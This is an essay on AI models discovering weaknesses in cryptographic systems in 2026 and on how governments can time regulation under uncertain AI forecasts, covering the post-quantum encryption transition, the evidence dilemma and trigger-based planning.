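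On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new cryptographic methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

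| Date | Document | Threat named | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | White House memorandum | Quantum computers | 2035 |
| June 2026 | Executive order | Quantum computers | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| December 2, 2026 | NSA advice | AI discoveries and quantum computers | Accelerate immediately |
| December 5, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI's plan for their own systems | AI discoveries | First half of 2027 |

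AI had overtaken the official timetable within six months, though the 2030 deadline might still have been early enough. The companies and the agencies agree there is no immediate threat to the public, and the experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Neither company has named the algorithms or given the dates of its discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how close the weaknesses are to a working attack, or how long the government had known.

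The deadline also matters less than it seems, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the years until the new encryption is in place, and *z* is the years until an attack works.

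If files must stay secret for ten years, an organisation that finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030 is safe only if no attack on the old encryption works before the end of 2040. Finishing in mid-2027 brings that date forward to mid-2037. By the same rule, the 2035 target set in 2022 protected such files only if quantum computers stayed too weak until 2045. The target was slow even for the threat it was designed to meet, so the failure to foresee AI's discoveries was only part of the problem.

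### Who saw it coming?

*Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) describes a long-standing assumption that quantum computers would be what broke public-key encryption. On June 2, 2026, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, stated that "AI isn't advancing cryptography" (*The Intersection of Encryption and AI*). He was describing the present, not making a forecast, but his description was out of date eight weeks later.

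On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found by its Mythos model. One roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that nobody yet used. The other slightly improved an old attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but was far from practical because it would take 2^89 operations and 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

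In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that public-key encryption depends on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied, which leaves "a lot of fertile ground" for AI. The HAWK attack applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and used no fundamentally new mathematics.

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) gave the clearest warning on September 9, twelve weeks before the NSA's. It argued that AI might become good at breaking encryption for the same reason it had become good at mathematics and programming, which is that results can be checked. An attack either recovers the key or doesn't. AI companies could also train models on weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen the ciphers. Only a few thousand people do research in the field, and perhaps a few hundred work on any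 one kind of post-quantum method, so AI could multiply the effort many times over. Pimpale urged governments and companies to build alternatives before they needed them.

A September Blockworks newsletter, *Can blockchains save the internet?*, similarly argued that quantum hardware improves slowly and in public, while an AI breakthrough could come without warning. Andersen Cheng, who heads a company that sells post-quantum products, also warned that AI running on ordinary computers might bring the threat to encryption closer (*Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*).

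People did foresee the possibility, but none of these writers gave a date or a probability, so their warnings can't be scored and an official would have had trouble turning them into a deadline. Green and Pimpale also wrote after the executive order. When the president signed it, there was little public evidence that AI could do original work on breaking ciphers. On the same day, intelligence officials from the US and its closest allies warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems were months away, not years (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*), but they were worried about software flaws. The order looks reasonable given the public evidence at the time, though it became outdated very quickly.

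### An accidental head start

Preparing for quantum computers also helped prepare for AI. The US standards agency NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. According to the joint statement, these standards use different mathematics and don't share the new weaknesses. Pimpale cites a NIST estimate that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If nobody had worried about quantum computers, that process would be starting now. Green thought this was about the best time for AI to get good at attacking ciphers.

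The people who planned the replacement were wrong about the cause and perhaps about the date, but they chose a remedy that worked for both threats. But organisations have used little of the time this gained. Artemis, a security company quoted in gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), found that 95% of its customers' digital certificates still used RSA-2048, an older method, and that none were post-quantum. The finding covers only one company's customers, but it dates from more than two years after the standards came out and 32 years after Shor's proof. A better forecast of AI wouldn't have fixed this, because these organisations hadn't acted on the forecast they had. Some equipment also has its encryption built in at the factory, so the owner must pay to replace it.

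Moving fast also has risks. Just before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The joint statement says the two findings are unrelated, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as a response to that research. The method doesn't break the standards in practice, but Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that had hurried to build HAWK into its hardware would be even worse off. The NSA therefore also recommends building systems whose algorithms are easy to swap. This protects against a bad forecast in either direction, including a mistaken belief that the new algorithms are safe.

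### Acting before the evidence is in

Officials could agree on a remedy for encryption long before they knew when they would need it, but they can't do this for most AI risks. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote for some thirty governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare, especially if capabilities improve suddenly.

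Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended on December 5, 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it before the report came out. By October 2025, Bengio and his colleagues had decided that a yearly report was too slow and had started publishing updates in between.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which assesses AI every five years, has shifted more. In 2016, its panel saw no imminent threat to humanity from AI and thought that trying to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI isn't one thing and its risks differ from field to field. The project's November 2026 report focuses on institutions falling behind what AI can do. However, the 95% of certificates that still use an old method suggest that institutions can fall behind even with perfect forecasts.

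The dilemma is less severe for rules that impose little burden and produce evidence. SB 53's reports will be useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and the state can repeal the law without much loss. The dilemma is most severe for rules, such as a halt to training larger models, that would cause large losses if the danger never came and would be impossible to introduce in time if it did.

### The case for waiting

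Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument against rushing AI policy in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They therefore expect AI's large effects to take decades, which would give governments time to respond to problems as they appear.

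Narayanan and Kapoor also think that preparing for superintelligence could make society less safe. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few companies, those companies gain power, a failure at one of them affects everyone, and fewer people can use AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as gathering better evidence about harms and strengthening defences.

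This argument is mostly about adoption, so it can hold even if forecasts about capability are far too low. AI's small effect on jobs and economic output so far fits it well. But it applies only to harms that require many people to adopt AI. An attack on encryption needs one capable attacker, and hospitals' caution about new software won't slow that attacker down. Even for such attacks, the essay's preference for general defences looks sound. The companies found the weaknesses before any known attacker did, and making encryption algorithms easy to replace is the kind of measure the essay recommends.

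Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft in 2022, its AI law would have barely covered ChatGPT. Slow procedure improved the Act by giving lawmakers time to see what they were regulating. The Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations may become outdated too, because newer models gain much of their ability from computing done while they answer, which the threshold doesn't count. The Commission can change the number without a new law, so that mistake would be easier to fix than the missing category would have been.

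Sometimes the expected technology doesn't arrive on time. In its November 2017 budget, the British government aimed to have fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021, in line with the industry's optimism, and in 2018 Parliament passed a law on how to insure them. No car had qualified as self-driving under that law by 2024, when Parliament passed a much fuller one. The 2018 law did little harm because it placed duties only on insurers of self-driving cars, and there were none to insure. A law requiring every carmaker to redesign its vehicles for 2021 would have been a costly mistake.

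### What the estimates leave out

Officials have estimated what some of these rules cost. In 2021, the Commission expected a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, to cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, or roughly 4% of its price, plus the cost of inspections and human oversight. In 2025, it expected its whole package of digital simplifications, including the AI amendments, to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, to post-quantum encryption by 2035 would cost $7.1 billion.

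None of these figures measures the cost of bad timing. That would require comparing a rule's costs and the harm it prevented with those of the same rule introduced earlier or later. The closest thing to an estimate for late rules comes from the biosecurity survey by Williams and colleagues, in which experts judged how much company safeguards and a law on screening DNA orders would together reduce the risk of an epidemic. But the experts were judging a hypothetical level of AI, and their answers don't separate the law's effect from that of the safeguards. The Commission's 4% is a starting point for rules that come too early, since a company that prepared for August 2026 paid for work it could have put off for 16 months. But that figure leaves out products that companies never built.

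### Plans without a date

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat AI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars. Planners decide how they would respond to an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is. A forecast of a 20% chance is little use to an official unless it also shows how a decision would change that chance.

They recommend setting triggers, observable events that would make a government revise its plans. Two of their examples are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. By June 2026, models could already recreate programs that would take people weeks, though these tasks had unusually clear tests of success. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. A government that had adopted these triggers at the start of 2026 would arguably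 have seen the first one met within months and be watching the second closely.

Such a plan depends on how often the government checks. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments will be too slow if AI's largest effects come in the late 2020s. The June executive order requires the NSA to report yearly on the progress of the encryption change in national security systems, starting by December 19, 2026.
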